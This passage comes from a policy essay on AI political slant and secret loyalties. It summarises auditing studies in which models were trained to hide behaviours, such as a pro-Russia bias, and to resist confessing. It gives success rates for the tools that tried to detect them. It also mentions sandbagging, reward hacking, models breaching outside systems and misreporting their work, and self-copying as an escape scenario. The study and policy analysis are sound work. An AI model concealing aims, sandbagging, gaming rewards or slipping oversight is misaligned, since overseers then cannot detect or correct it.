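Censored Chinese models can recognise many of their own false answers, but checking for falsehoods would not catch a slanted answer made up of true statements, so testers also have to measure what answers leave out. For the shooting in the port city, they could list the main facts before reading any answers: the soldiers fired, people died, some protesters threw stones, officers testified that they came under fire, and a judge found that they had not. They would then ask the chatbot about the shooting a few hundred times. If the stone-throwing appeared in nine out of ten answers and the deaths in only two, the chatbot would be slanted even if everything it said was true.

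However, somebody has to choose the list, and the party that disputes the judge's finding would choose a different one. Testers can partly avoid this problem by also asking about a similar shooting under a government of the opposite politics. If the chatbot describes the dead in one case and the stones in the other, it is slanted no matter which list is fairer.

### Searching a model for hidden aims

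A secret loyalty is harder to find than an open slant. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then had teams that didn't know the aim search for it with auditing tools. The aim was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

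This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the aim wasn't political. The same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In a similar game described by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on ability tests, and questioning the models was not enough to identify them.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the search thousands of times:

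1. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up.
2. Some copies learned the behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations, mixed with as many ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.
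3. They then trained each copy not to confess, by a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. This tool uses a second AI to write many different openings, which the model continues as raw text outside the chat format. A model may reveal in such text what it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

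Detection was hardest in models that had learned from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The success rate for these models averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would presumably choose that kind of training.

Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder (the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona"), and 15 times with each of two prompting tools. One method, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false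 leads.

Human experts with more time might do better than these figures suggest. But ten guesses is generous, and an aim planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually. All 56 models had something hidden in them, so the experiment can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that didn't. A regulator would need to know that error rate before punishing a company for a hidden loyalty.

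The best tools didn't need the model's weights, but they did need ways of prompting it that ordinary apps don't offer. A company could give auditors that access without giving them a copy of the model.

### The American rules

The federal government has so far tried to influence the political slant of AI models through its purchases and through consumer protection law. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy*. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask sellers for documents about their models, such as acceptable use policies, but generally not for the weights.

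The order covers only what the government buys, so a company could sell the government a neutral model and offer the public a slanted one. But because maintaining two versions costs money, the government's idea of neutrality may also shape the models offered to the public.

A second order, signed on December 11, 2025, concerned state laws that, in the administration's view, force models to give untrue answers. Its main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which the state has since replaced. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides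 state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The FTC published a proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies an old law against deceptive practices to companies that sell AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers.
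2. Customers reasonably rely on this.
3. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, misleads those customers.
4. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

The FTC doesn't count honest errors as deception. It distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", false answers that result from the limits of the technology, as Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* explains. This is close to the distinction between intended deception and error. Unintended deception doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a company whose ratings reward flattery hasn't chosen any particular falsehood.

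In principle, the proposal also covers slanted answers that contain only true statements. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* notes that courts have let the FTC act against half-truths and omissions as well as outright falsehoods. The instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump could fit this description.

Deliberate deception would be difficult to prove. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the agency has no test that separates a mistake from a deliberate distortion, and that models often answer the same question differently. Records of changes to a model would help more than further testing, because they are evidence of intent.

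The proposal creates no new legal duties by itself. Comments closed on July 31, and by early September the FTC hadn't said when it would issue a final version.

Critics object to different parts of the statement. Moriarty thinks its theory of deception is fairly aggressive, but says it barely argues that federal law overrides state law, which was the purpose of the order. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that companies have no unaltered model to return to. Post-training shapes every answer a chatbot gives, so this is a strong objection to the idea of a naturally truthful output. The objection is weaker when a company has given its model a specific secret instruction, because investigators can compare that instruction with what the company told its customers.

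The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the FTC would end up deciding which views are truthful. There is some reason for concern in the agency's own announcement, where its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy should advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. A commission that answers to the president may be slow to act against a chatbot that flatters him.

Ferguson's FTC has gone further on the dangers of AI agents. On September 30 it disclosed that it was investigating the industry after models had entered outside websites or government systems during tests. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14, and on October 26 demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands concern safety incidents, marketing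 and privacy, not political slant.

Ferguson rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He says company logs show that the systems were following instructions, and that the people who gave those instructions should be responsible. This approach works when somebody ordered the deception. It works for loss of control only if instructions can explain everything a system does, but models have made false reports about their work that nobody requested.

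### The European ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique distorts people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions make the ban a poor fit for most political deception. If the student believes the ministry's version and puts it in an essay, it's hard to say what decision she has made or what significant harm she has suffered. The harm lies in what thousands of students come to believe over many years. A chatbot that gave voters a false polling date would be an easier case, because each voter would lose something definite.

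### Plans in Congress

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders plans several AI bills and wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how AI companies use people's data. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

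Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026, before the election. It would make companies that train the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. But the package it came from would also suspend some state laws for three years (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Suspending that law would make a model's slant harder to trace, unless the federal rules required similar summaries.

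A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further, requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill a "federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

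Leading senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill before the election. Reuters, as quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reported that the bill would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in court.

### Sacks's case against a central approver

David Sacks thinks such powers would produce the Orwellian AI he fears. On the All-In podcast of November 7, 2026, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI and require the leading models to get its approval. "The regulators give their notes on it," he said, and a company couldn't release its model until it had dealt with them. He expected those notes to cover "disinformation and misinformation", and he compared them with the pressure officials put on social media companies during the Covid pandemic.

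The argument is strong because officials who approve models could influence them without issuing a formal order. A company with a finished model loses money every week it waits, so officials could raise a concern and let the company guess what would satisfy them. Every competitor would face the same officials, so their chatbots could start to lean the same way. Of the conditions for control over belief, this is the one open countries are furthest from meeting. China's registration and testing rules are the best evidence for the argument.

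Sacks objects to Sanders's plan for public ownership on similar grounds. Sanders argues that the plan would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The same power might let a government block AI answers that would embarrass it.

He would rely on competition instead. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, reports that in August 2025 he argued that close competition among five American companies prevented an Orwellian outcome in which a single model or faction dominates. He also praised open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they give users more control.

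Sacks's opponents can reply that an AI's owner can deceive people without the government's help. Musk changed what Grok told everyone without asking any official, and competition didn't stop him, though it gave Grok's users alternatives. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the market also disciplines companies whose models are repeatedly unreliable, but this works only when customers notice the falsehoods.

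Officials can also gain leverage without an approving agency. The purchasing order and the FTC's proposal both give the present administration some influence over what counts as a truthful model, and Cato's objection to the FTC closely resembles Sacks's objection to the Democrats. Existing departments can also approve models. In 2026, after a national-security directive had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, Freedom Bunker quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Nothing indicates that the department asked for different political answers, but a less scrupulous one could have done so.

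Sacks is right that the power to approve models is dangerous, but he applies the point unevenly. The danger depends on what officials may consider, whether they must give reasons in public, and whether a court can overrule them. A law that let them block a model only for specific abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, would give them less discretion than one that mentioned "disinformation". Sacks could answer that such limits tend to loosen after a crisis, and the history of emergency powers partly supports this.

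### Transparency and independent auditors

Other people would let outsiders inspect models but not decide what the models say. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. An auditor who can publish a finding but can't block a release has much less leverage to pressure a developer into making its model answer favourably about the president.

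Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that forcing companies to admit an ideological bias would violate the First Amendment, because the government can't make speakers label themselves as partisans. A requirement to publish the system prompt would probably fare better in court, since companies would have to release a document rather than state an opinion. Companies might still challenge it as interference with their editorial choices.

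Auditors can be captured too. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. If the government picks the auditor and requires a clean report before release, the auditor in effect decides what can be released. Several auditors with different funders would be harder to control, and could check one another's lists of facts.

### Remedies against both fears

| Remedy | Effect on political deception | Effect on loss of control |
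|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Lowers the risk if their owners disagree | May raise it, since companies in a race have less time for safety tests |
| Models that anyone can download | Mixed: outsiders can examine them and avoid filters, but can also plant falsehoods | Raises it, because nobody can recall every copy |
| Government approval before release | May raise it, by giving one body leverage over every company | Lowers it, if the tests find dangerous abilities and aims |
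| Part public ownership | Raises it if the government uses its votes to shape answers | May lower it, if the government blocks dangerous decisions |
| Fines for undisclosed steering | Lowers it if the enforcer is impartial | Little effect |
| Published prompts and summaries of training data | Lowers it | Little effect |
| Warnings to users | Lowers it somewhat | Almost none |
| Records of changes, with two people approving each | Lowers it, especially for insiders who act alone | Lowers it, because investigators can trace where a behaviour came from |
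| Independent auditors with deep access but no veto | Lowers it | Lowers it, if the company acts on what they find |

The two remedies Sacks favours help most against political deception, the danger he takes seriously, but may increase the risk from AI autonomy, which he dismisses. Requiring approval before release helps most against autonomy but may make political deception worse. This helps explain why the two camps talk past each other, since each sees the other's safeguard as a danger.

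Records and independent audits help with both fears, because an investigator uses much the same tools to search a model for loyalty to a general as for an aim of its own, and needs the same training records to find out how either arose. But the success rates in *AuditBench* are too low for anyone to rely on audits alone. Giving auditors copies of the weights also creates more places from which someone could steal them, so auditors should work on the company's own computers where possible.

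If auditors without a veto discovered that a model was copying itself onto outside machines, publishing a report wouldn't be enough, and somebody would need the authority to shut the model down. That authority could belong to a body with no say over political answers, which would have to show a court that the model had dangerous abilities or was escaping its owner's control. The auditors who compare what chatbots say about elections and history would have no power to shut down a model.

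Secret loyalty is the hardest case for this division because it involves both fears. A model that secretly serves one party is dangerous if an army uses it, so the safety body would have good reason to act. But a government could also accuse a chatbot of secret loyalty only because its answers favour the opposition. The court would therefore need evidence of how the model came to behave that way, such as training records or a planted trigger, and would have to refuse to treat the political answers themselves as proof.
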